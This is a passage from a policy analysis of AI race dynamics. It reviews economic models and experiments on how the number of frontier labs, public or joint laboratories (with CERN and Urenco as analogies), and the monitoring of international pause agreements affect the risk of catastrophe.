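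A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe happens, each lab has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize P for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a full year multiplies them by about 2.5, which helps a lot but doesn't guarantee a win.

Going slower gives safety research more time to make later models less dangerous. Gan calls the resulting fall in cumulative hazard, per extra month of delay, the value of a month. (The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe. If it adds up to H over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718.) In equilibrium, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

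Nr + k(N − 1)P/(P + NB).

Here r is the discount rate, the share of its reward's value that a lab loses for each month of delay, and k measures how strongly a head start affects who wins the prize. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, k at 7.5 percent a month and P at three times B.

The formula compares what a lab loses by waiting with what it gains. A lab that waits a month loses r, plus k × (N − 1)/N × P/(P + NB) because its chance of winning the prize falls. Each lab carries one Nth of the industry's hazard, so by waiting it saves only one Nth of the value of a month. The hurdle is therefore N times the lab's loss. For three labs this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6 = 8.25 percent a month. If a common rule made all the labs wait together, their chances of winning would not change and they would take the whole hazard into account, so the hurdle would be just r.

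| Racing labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe | Hurdle if each lab's hazard is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 7.5 |

These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose k so that three racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The row for three labs is therefore an input, and the table is useful for how the other rows differ from it. Adding a third lab makes far more difference than adding a fourth, and adding a fifth makes none because four labs already put everything they can into research. With three American companies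 at the frontier and several Chinese ones close behind, the world may already be at the point in this table where another lab makes little or no difference.

The calibration also works only if the danger is rather high. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of k produces the assumed race, because even without a prize for speed, labs would want to go faster than that. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the right number for the model is probably higher, but the table is of little use to readers who think the danger is small.

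Labs in this model race because the prize depends on speed and because no lab counts all the hazard from its own research. These two causes reinforce each other. With three labs, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent if the prize no longer depended on speed, and to 33 percent if each lab counted all of that hazard but still competed for the prize. A common rule on research would remove both causes and lower the risk to 6 percent.

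In Gan's model, common safety standards reduce risk much less than pacing does. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would still be 54 percent. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary safety pledge by six companies, to slow the race.

### Why some models favour more labs

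Gan's basic version divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so each newcomer reduces the share that every lab counts as its own. This is a strange assumption, because a new lab would bring its own models and its own ways to fail. Gan therefore also tries a version in which each lab's hazard stays the same however many labs there are. In that version, the hurdle (last column of the table) peaks at three labs and then falls, so a fourth or fifth lab could make the others slightly more patient. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because each newcomer adds its own hazard.

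*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) goes further, although Polborn also helped produce the fragmentation result. In its model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but the loosest choice determines the risk for everyone. Two rivals are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful. This is because a developer who loosens restrictions suffers the full harm of a catastrophe no matter how many others die too, while a small gain in strength is less likely to win the prize in a larger field.

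Adding developers lowers the probability of catastrophe in Polborn's formula, but only modestly at first. If the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe and strength matters moderately in the contest, the probability is 6.7 percent with two developers, 6.1 percent with three and 4.5 percent with five. If strength matters ten times as much, the figures are 42, 39 and 32 percent.

There are two reasons not to rely on this as a case for dispersal. First, the figures describe the most careful equilibrium, but with any number of developers there is also an equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions. Second, the developer who most wants to win determines how much restraint the others can keep up. A new lab could be that developer, so how much it wants to win may matter more than the fact that it adds a competitor.

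The models differ mostly in which dangers a lab takes into account. If adding labs makes each one feel less responsible, it encourages racing. If each lab always faces the full consequences of its own haste, adding labs may calm the race, as long as the new labs don't bring much new danger themselves. Because real frontier labs can fail independently, Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab is the more realistic one for a newcomer. In that version, more labs are worse mainly because there are more places for something to go wrong.

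### If every lab published its findings

In Gan's model, the race would end if every lab published each capability finding immediately, because all labs would then work from one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer affect who won the prize. A lab's extra research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion. The lab would then weigh the gain from speed against the whole hazard, and the hurdle would fall to r, as it does under a common rule.

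Real open releases fall well short of this ideal. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and most labs keep some of their research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan's model leaves out. Open-weight models fall even further short, because their developers often withhold the data and experiments that would help others build the next model.

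The result also holds only if every lab takes part. If the European Future AI Initiative published everything while the American labs published nothing, those labs would get its findings and keep racing one another.

### How people behave in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race in pairs for money. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Each player acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps.

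Choosing Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players got 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe one got 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2.

Only the winner faced the risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the group, of losing all their money from the game, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, and still chose it 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups.

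The researchers registered two main predictions beforehand, and both failed. The 90 percent group was no more careful than the 60 percent group, and people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices. The findings about rivalry come from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest is that players tended to copy each other. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

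The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some conditions, mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. That effect is barely statistically significant if the analysis includes each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

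The copying is more relevant to dispersal. If labs behave the same way, one careless lab could make the others less careful, and a larger group of labs is more likely to include a careless one. But every race in the experiment had two players, so the experiment can't show what a third would do. Also, neither player's choices could cause a disaster for the other.

### Whether AI competition has a finish line

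All three main models have an endpoint, whether that is the first powerful AI, AGI or the end of a takeoff. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no such endpoint. They see it as an open-ended accumulation of abilities in which neither side can win for good without conquering or permanently disabling its rival.

They add that knowledge about AI leaks, so a leader's progress also speeds up its followers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it disclosed little about the method, but the release proved that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Labs also learn from rivals by reading their published papers, hiring their staff and using distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three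 Chinese developers that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The short leads at the frontier are consistent with knowledge spreading in these ways.

The objection is strongest against Armstrong and colleagues, who assume the winner takes everything. It is weaker against Gan, who assumes the winner only gets a larger share. One of Gan's checks shows how much risk remains if the objection is partly right. If a head start is worth half as much as in the main calibration, the risk with three labs falls from 75 to 49 percent. That drop is slightly bigger than the one from removing a lab, but the remaining risk is still far higher than it would be under a common rule.

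Labs can also race without a finish line. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose profits at every moment rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race forever. If it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, and if it is high, only restraint can. The last result is the opposite of the suicide region, seemingly because a firm that would lose a steady stream of profits has more reason to be careful than one that could win a decisive advantage over everybody else.

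Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while. Firms that see each other's progress can slow down together and speed up again if one of them cheats. The older model in *Racing to the precipice* leaves out this benefit of openness because its teams choose once and can't react. In that model, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities.

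The objection is weakest on AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson reply that a lead gained this way would last only if growth were exponential, which they find doubtful because of diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They may be right. But in Gan's scenario, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning, so even a few months' lead would then be a very large lead in capability. Labs and governments that expect this have a reason to race now, whether or not it happens.

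### Adding, dividing and moving labs

Addition, where someone founds a lab with resources from outside frontier AI, is closest to Gan's model, because each new lab in that model brings its own computing power. The effect on the other labs' speed is uncertain, but total risk rises in both versions of the model, or stays level once four labs are racing at full speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study division, and in their model more labs are clearly worse. Relocation leaves the number of labs unchanged, so it has no effect in any of these models. If moving a lab to another country matters, it must be because of what governments do.

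The similarity of the labs also matters. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are closely related. They also find an opposing effect, in which firms hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A European lab working on a different kind of AI may therefore put less pressure on the leaders than one building another large language model.

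The Armstrong model can account for borders through enmity (e) between labs. With three labs that know nothing about their capabilities and µ = 1, the risk of disaster is 33 percent if e is 0.5 and 67 percent if e is 1. Going from three labs to six while e stays at 0.5 would also raise it to 67 percent. So splitting the same labs between hostile governments could increase the risk as much as doubling their number.

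High enmity is plausible between states that fear military defeat. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. A company has much less to fear from losing customers to a competitor.

States can also sabotage or attack their rivals, which companies mostly can't. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The prospect of decisive new weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes this worse. A new host country adds to these dangers only if it is hostile to an existing one, or if an existing one sees it as part of a hostile camp. France and the United States, for example, compete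 for AI business, but neither is likely to attack the other's data centres.

A lab far behind the leaders may have little effect, whichever country it is in. In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, and in the restrained equilibrium the leader can pause while the follower catches up. Distant labs matter slightly more in Gan's contest. With Gan's value of k, a lab that would arrive eight months after three evenly matched leaders has about a 15 percent chance of winning the prize. That chance falls to 12 percent for a lab one year behind and 5 percent for a lab two years behind.

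By this measure, the Chinese labs already count in the race, while a European lab with a model two years behind the frontier hardly does. The European lab could still matter if the leaders agreed to slow down, because it would keep advancing.

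## Whether a cautious public or joint laboratory could slow the race

In the models so far, a new lab is one more competitor that wants to win. The best theoretical case for adding a lab is that a government could found one that puts safety first. The economists Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such a lab could sometimes help, even though their own model counts against splitting the same resources among more firms. According to a UChicago Harris article on their work (2026), the lab could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to take more care.

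### How a careful rival could slow the others

A lab has reason to fear losing the race both because it would miss the prize and because it would have to live with whatever its rival had built in a hurry. If one lab convincingly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, it becomes less likely to win, and a win by that lab would be less dangerous. Its rivals then have less reason to hurry, so they can move some of their resources into safety.

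That argument works best for a lab that is already in the race. A new public lab also adds a competitor, which pushes the other way. A toy race, simpler than the published model and with invented numbers, shows how the two effects compare. Each lab puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is x divided by the total speed of all the labs, and its AGI has a 0.4x chance of causing a catastrophe. A working AGI is worth 1 to the lab that builds it, and a catastrophe costs every lab 1. If a lab's rivals have a total speed of Y, its expected payoff is

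[x(1 − 0.8x) − H] / (x + Y).

H is the sum of each rival's speed multiplied by its chance of causing a catastrophe. Two private labs each settle on putting half of their resources into speed (x = 0.5). The cautious public lab in the table has as many resources as a private one but puts only a quarter of them into speed, so its AGI would be 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe.

| Labs in the race | Share of private labs' resources going to speed | Probability of catastrophe |
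|---|---|---|
| Two private labs | 50% | 20% |
| Two private labs and a public lab that races like them | 63% | 25% |
| Two private labs and a cautious public lab that keeps its gains | 55% | 20% |
| Two private labs and a cautious public lab that shares its gains | 47% | 17% |
| One private lab and a cautious public lab | 39% | 13% |

In the third row, the private labs speed up because they have one more rival. The risk stays about the same only because the careful lab sometimes wins. In the fourth row, each private lab gets half the value of a working AGI if the public lab builds it, so the private labs have less to lose if the public lab wins, and they slow down. The break-even share in this example is a third. The last row has the lowest risk because the careful lab replaces a racing lab. Dziuda's own advice is close to that row. She told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the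 number of competitors and then support those that remain.

Gan also calculates what happens when a lab already in the race holds back. If one of three labs cuts its capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If the careful lab cuts to 10 percent instead, its rivals reduce theirs only to 46 percent.

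When one lab slows down, its rivals may even speed up. In Gan's model, when one of N labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize for leadership is more than N(N − 2) times the value of each lab's ordinary business. Any prize is enough with two labs, but it must be more than three times that value with three labs, eight times with four, and 15 times with five. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to backfire when there are more labs, as there would be under dispersal by addition.

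### What such a lab would need, and what EFAI has

A cautious lab can slow its rivals only if it is capable enough for them to care about it. If the public lab in the fourth row had a tenth of the resources, the private labs would cut their speed from 50 percent to only 49.6 percent. According to UChicago Harris, Switzerland is advancing a similar public model. The best-known Swiss result so far is Apertus, an open 70-billion-parameter model that two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. OpenAI is very unlikely to have changed any plans because of it. EFAI has the same problem, with less than a hundredth of OpenAI's chips, but it could suddenly become important if its work on alternatives to large language models produced a breakthrough.

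Rivals must also believe that the lab will stay careful, and find out quickly when it slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop developing if the other did. Both may race until disaster if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, and they always do if neither trusts the other to be rational. Better monitoring usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

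The Élysée announcement commits EFAI to being non-profit and open, but not to going slowly. A non-profit lab has less to gain from winning the race, but any start-ups that came out of it would compete like other companies. The member states plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body for joint projects, and the Commission must approve its statutes. The founders could make a stronger commitment by writing into those statutes a minimum share of computing power for safety research and a level of capability at which the lab would stop until outside testers agreed that it could continue. If changing those clauses required the consent of all seven states, a single new government could not remove them. Joint control would make the commitment more believable, because seven governments would be slow to agree to a change.

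Finally, the lab must not help followers catch up. If a careful lab leaks its best methods, less careful labs can reach the frontier without doing the work themselves. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* suggests that a single project might be easier to protect than several, since attackers would have fewer places to attack. EFAI would add more of these places, and it would publish many of its results openly, so followers could use them without stealing anything.

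Openness does help, because private labs have less to fear from a rival whose discoveries they can use. The best solution is probably to share the benefits widely but restrict access to dangerous methods. For example, EFAI could give outsiders cheap access to its models while withholding the training methods that made them dangerous. Its founders would have to choose this policy before the lab had anything worth stealing.

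### Proposals for joint laboratories

The least restrictive idea is a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has compared her plans for pooled AI research with CERN since 2024. In 2025 the think tank CFG published a blueprint for a lab that would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost €30–35 billion over three years. That is at least 25 times as much per year as EFAI will get, even counting EFAI's free computing time. Members would share chips, staff and results, but the lab would not restrict anyone else. It would therefore add one lab and give several more governments a stake in it.

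At the other extreme is MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Its member states would make it the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, while still allowing others to build narrow systems for particular tasks. The consortium would be highly secure, and its members would share the benefits. This would put one lab under many governments, the opposite of China's present arrangement of many labs under one government. If the ban on other developers held, it would end the race. But a ban without the United States and China would leave out nearly every frontier lab, and the proposal deliberately does not address political feasibility.

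Other plans start with the middle powers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a network of non-profit public labs in several countries to work on safety and on defences against rogue AI. He wanted several labs so that no single failure or takeover could ruin the whole effort. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Bengio co-wrote in 2025, proposes that middle powers pool their money, chips and researchers to build advanced AI together. Such an alliance could bind its own members but not the leading labs. It would slow those labs only if it became a serious competitor, or if its members together made up a market they were unwilling to lose.

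*Who's Driving?* (2025) argues that countries should find it easier to cooperate on AGI than on nuclear weapons, since they could gain faster and safer progress as well as avoid harm. It says this cooperation depends on credible verification, sanctions that grow with the offence, and control over who may enter. It also draws on CERN, which it describes as shared infrastructure with veto rights. In fact, each CERN member state has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority, although the members try hard to reach consensus.

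Countries could also share the gains without building a new lab. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting one or more companies build AGI while encouraging investors worldwide to own shares in them. Governments would set the rules for responsible development and reduce the risk that one state seizes the company. In the toy race, this would provide the benefit of the fourth row without adding a competitor. A country that owned part of the winner would have less reason to build a rival. But small shareholders have little say over safety, and foreign owners might not believe an American promise not to seize AGI once it existed.

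*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) also puts less emphasis on building a new lab. A group of experts convened by the economist Monika Schnitzer, with Daniel Privitera as editorial lead, wrote it without funding from companies, governments or EU institutions. They think Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI, either from foreign companies or by developing its own. The strategy covers both but concentrates on foreign access because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Foreign access also has the advantage of adding no competitor to the race. But it is hard to guarantee, because an American government willing to cut off access in a crisis could probably break a contract too. This is why some Europeans want their own lab despite the cost.

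### What CERN and Urenco suggest

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. CERN's convention requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. The arrangement has lasted more than 70 years, and physicists using CERN's Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012. So governments can share the cost of expensive equipment for decades, and good scientists will come to use it.

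CERN's lesson for safety is much weaker. A government that learns about the Higgs boson a year late loses nothing of military or commercial value, so CERN's members have little reason to cheat or withhold results. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Frontier AI has enormous commercial and military value, so states in a joint AI laboratory would be under much greater pressure to withhold results or leave. CERN also never had to persuade a private company to slow down.

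The uranium company Urenco is a closer comparison because enriched uranium can fuel power stations or bombs. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed to jointly develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and decides unanimously on matters such as safeguards and technology transfer, which gave cautious partners real influence. In the late 1970s, for example, the Dutch parliament held out for stricter safeguards on uranium for Brazil than the other partners wanted. Urenco is still one of the world's largest suppliers of enriched uranium, so joint political control did not ruin the business.

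Urenco failed badly on security. In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took a job at an Amsterdam subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the plant in Almelo, where he helped translate secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and lists of suppliers, and later led its enrichment programme. His network went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

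National projects leak too, as when the American physicist Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos. But Urenco's structure made Khan's theft easier, because the partners had to exchange designs and each depended on the others' contractors. A joint AI lab would have the same weakness, and the damage would come sooner. Khan's team needed years to build working centrifuges from the stolen designs, but someone who copies a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have the chips.

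Urenco's technology also offers a partial remedy. A French enrichment plant has used Urenco-designed centrifuges since 2011 on "black box" terms, so its operator can run the machines without learning how to build them. A joint AI lab could similarly keep a model's weights at one well-guarded site and let all its members use the model through a secure server. Members would have to trust whoever guarded the site, so they would probably want staff there and a say over any shutdown.

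### Political pressure to catch up

The main counterargument is that a public lab would race like any other. Politicians who spend a billion euros on a lab usually want it to lead. At the Paris conference where EFAI began, Emmanuel Macron said of European AI in general, "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Telecompaper describes EFAI as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers, and a lab can reduce that reliance only if its models are nearly as good as theirs.

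OpenAI's history supports the reply. It began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity without having to make money. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A year later it set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power, and it has been one of the main competitors ever since. Parliaments would have to renew a public lab's budget, and they might be just as impatient as investors.

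Public labs can be cautious even when they face competition, though. After an accident damaged the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, CERN took 14 months to repair it and then ran it at half its design energy, even though an American laboratory was also searching for the Higgs boson. But CERN was protecting its own machine, which is easier than giving up an advantage to protect others.

European leaders want Europe to go faster, but they also want to slow the frontier. In September 2026, von der Leyen said she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts "to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). It is natural for a follower to ask the leading labs to slow down while it speeds up, but this also gives those labs good reason to doubt that a European lab would slow down once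 it caught up.

The reply is strongest on timing. A lab that starts far behind has to move fast for years before its caution can influence anyone, and during those years it is much like the racing public lab in the second row of the table. The founders can promise to slow down at a certain level of capability, but their successors will face that decision just when the lab has become competitive. A government that already hosts a leading lab could avoid this problem by using ownership or law to make that lab more cautious, which would not add a competitor. For now, the United States is in a much better position to do that than Europe.

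## How more parties and closer rivals affect agreements to slow down

One cautious lab can slow the frontier only a little because its rivals can keep going, so slowing the whole frontier takes an agreement. Economists and political scientists have long argued that having more parties makes cooperation harder. That is probably true for AI too, but how close the parties are to one another and how much computing power each has matter at least as much.

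### Why small groups cooperate more easily

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups are better than large ones at providing benefits that everyone shares. In a large group, each member gets only a small part of the benefit from its own contribution, and the others may hardly notice if it stops contributing. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, list three main influences on cooperation between states: the number of players, how far their interests overlap, and how much they care about their future dealings.

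The political scientist Kenneth Oye identified three problems that extra players cause, according to adambrown.info's *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*. Negotiating and gathering information take more effort. The chance grows that one government cares little about the future and defects, which can lead the others to defect too. Punishing the defector becomes a collective-action problem.

No court can force a country to keep a treaty, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no country gains by staying out or by breaking its promises. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found in two models that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proved a version of Olson's claim, using a proof that depends on which threats countries would really carry out.

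Suppose that a country loses 4 points by restraining itself, and that each country that does so gives every country, including itself, 3 points. If two countries both restrain themselves, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. If one stops restraining itself, the other would get 3 − 4 = −1 by continuing alone, so it stops too and both end up with 0. Both countries know this, so the agreement holds.

With three countries, each gets 9 − 4 = 5. If one leaves, the other two still get 2 each by continuing, which is better than the 0 they would get by giving up. The country that leaves can therefore expect them to continue, and it gets 6 instead of 5, so in this example even three countries are too many for the agreement to hold.

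The number of countries that can sustain an agreement depends on the costs and benefits of restraint. If each country's restraint costs it 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1, then 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only a net 1 from it. Barrett finds more generally that agreements among nearly all countries hold when there is little to gain from them. Governments usually obey the treaties they sign, but this doesn't solve the problem because they remain free not to sign.

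Nearly every country joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett explains that the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The difficult part was attracting poorer countries and stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty, so members offered poorer countries financial help and restricted trade with non-members.

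Few of the countries that joined the Montreal Protocol had ever made much of the chemicals it restricts. A small number of companies, mostly in industrial countries, produced most of the world's supply, and the treaty could take effect once 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly argues that it would help to limit climate talks to the twenty or so largest emitters. An AI slowdown could also start with the few countries that host leading labs. But they would have to give up far more than countries did when they replaced the gas in refrigerators, at least if they think AI will determine which country has the strongest army.

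AI also differs from the example with three countries, where each country's restraint adds the same benefit. If two countries pause and a third races ahead, the third may spoil most of the benefit for everyone. The two that paused would have good reason to restart, so the third can't count on them to stay paused. This makes free-riding less attractive than Barrett's model implies, but it also means a single departure could end the agreement.

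### What is wrong with multiplying probabilities

A common shortcut estimates the probability that all N parties to an agreement comply as p^N, where p is the probability that each one complies. With p = 0.9, that is 73 percent for three parties and 35 percent for ten, which makes large agreements look unlikely to hold.

The calculation assumes that parties decide independently, but governments watch one another and depend on the same inspectors. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that inspections work, in which case everyone complies, and that otherwise each party independently has a 50 percent chance of complying. Each party's overall chance of complying is still 90 percent, but the chance that all parties comply is now 82.5 percent with three parties and 80 percent with ten, so the extra seven barely lower it. When this agreement fails, however, about half of the parties cheat at once.

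The shortcut also assumes that every party matters equally. If only three of the ten could overtake a paused leader, the chance that all three comply is 73 percent. And p is unlikely to stay the same as N grows, because a government's willingness to comply depends on what it expects from the others and on how quickly they could respond if it cheated.

### How the response window shrinks during a pause

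Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies this problem for two countries, building on the same economist's work on racing labs. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Its speed is

a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If a is constant and the leader halts, the follower catches up after

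ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

In the main case, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and has to rely on its own slow research, so it needs 12.0 months to make up a six-month gap. This is also why scaling01's estimate of the forward-looking lag for Chinese models is so much longer than the backward-looking one. But Gan took the 12 months from an AI Futures Project scenario and calculated the diffusion share from it, so neither number was measured.

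Now suppose both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. They keep adding chips, and installed computing power doubles every six months. If the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12.0 months to reach the leader. If it starts after one year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, although the visible gap hasn't changed. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme, which is zero in the main case.

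Gan then asks whether the countries would keep such an agreement. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheater within the window, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Let w be the window in months and m the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

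3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, which means a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least about 0.032. Halving the window doubles the m required.

In this example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that level, inspectors can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, a higher m could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept it.

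The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause by the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's 19-month limit depends on invented payoffs, so it doesn't show that this plan would fail after 19 months. Under the very high risks in the AI Futures Project's own scenario, the agreement in Gan's model works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. With a much lower risk, the agreement lasts little more than a day, because the countries gain too little from it to make monitoring worthwhile.

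There are two further reasons for caution. Deterrence only means that cheating isn't worth the risk, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in the main case a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The more reliable finding is that a long pause needs better monitoring over time if the stock of chips keeps growing.

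### Rivals with computing power of their own

The agreement is much harder to sustain when the follower depends less on diffusion. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the same monitoring cost the agreement never starts.

| Rival at the start of the pause | Response window at the start (months) | Response window after two years (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
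|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 5.7 | month 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 61% of progress from diffusion | 9.1 | 3.6 | month 8.0 |
| Six months behind, 41% of progress from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.6 | month 2.5 |
| Six months behind, with the leader's computing power | 4.4 | 1.2 | never starts |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 3.9 | month 12.4 |
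| Level, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 1.7 | never starts |

The last two rows need a different definition of the window. If two countries are exactly level, either can pull ahead on the first day of cheating, so the window depends on how big a lead has to be before the other can't recover. Nobody knows how big that is. If a six-month lead is enough, level rivals have no workable agreement in Gan's example at the baseline cost of monitoring. If it takes 12 months, they have about a year.

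These results suggest that a new lab that mostly learns from American models leaves the leader a fairly long response window. A lab that is just as far behind but has its own large data centres and strong research leaves a much shorter window. A new European lab with one of Europe's gigafactories mostly to itself could therefore make a future slowdown harder to police than a European lab on today's budgets would.

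### What makes a pause last longer

Cheaper monitoring helps most. Halving its cost keeps the main-case agreement going until month 31.8, after which too little of a 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. Halving the cost would also allow an agreement with the follower that has as much computing power as the leader, though by Gan's formula that agreement would last only about five months.

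Cooperation also lasts longer if the leader can restart quickly. It ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. But a lab that keeps its staff and chips ready to restart is also ready to cheat, which is a problem for negotiators. Slower growth in computing power would avoid that problem. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would again end at month 10.9, so limiting new chips could be as useful as a faster response.

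The countries can also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In the main case, the follower is half as productive at safety research as the leader. Raising its productivity to the leader's level makes the pause safer for both, so each has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. In Gan's illustration, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. This might be the easiest term to negotiate, since neither country has to give up more capability than the pause already requires.

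### National limits with a rival abroad

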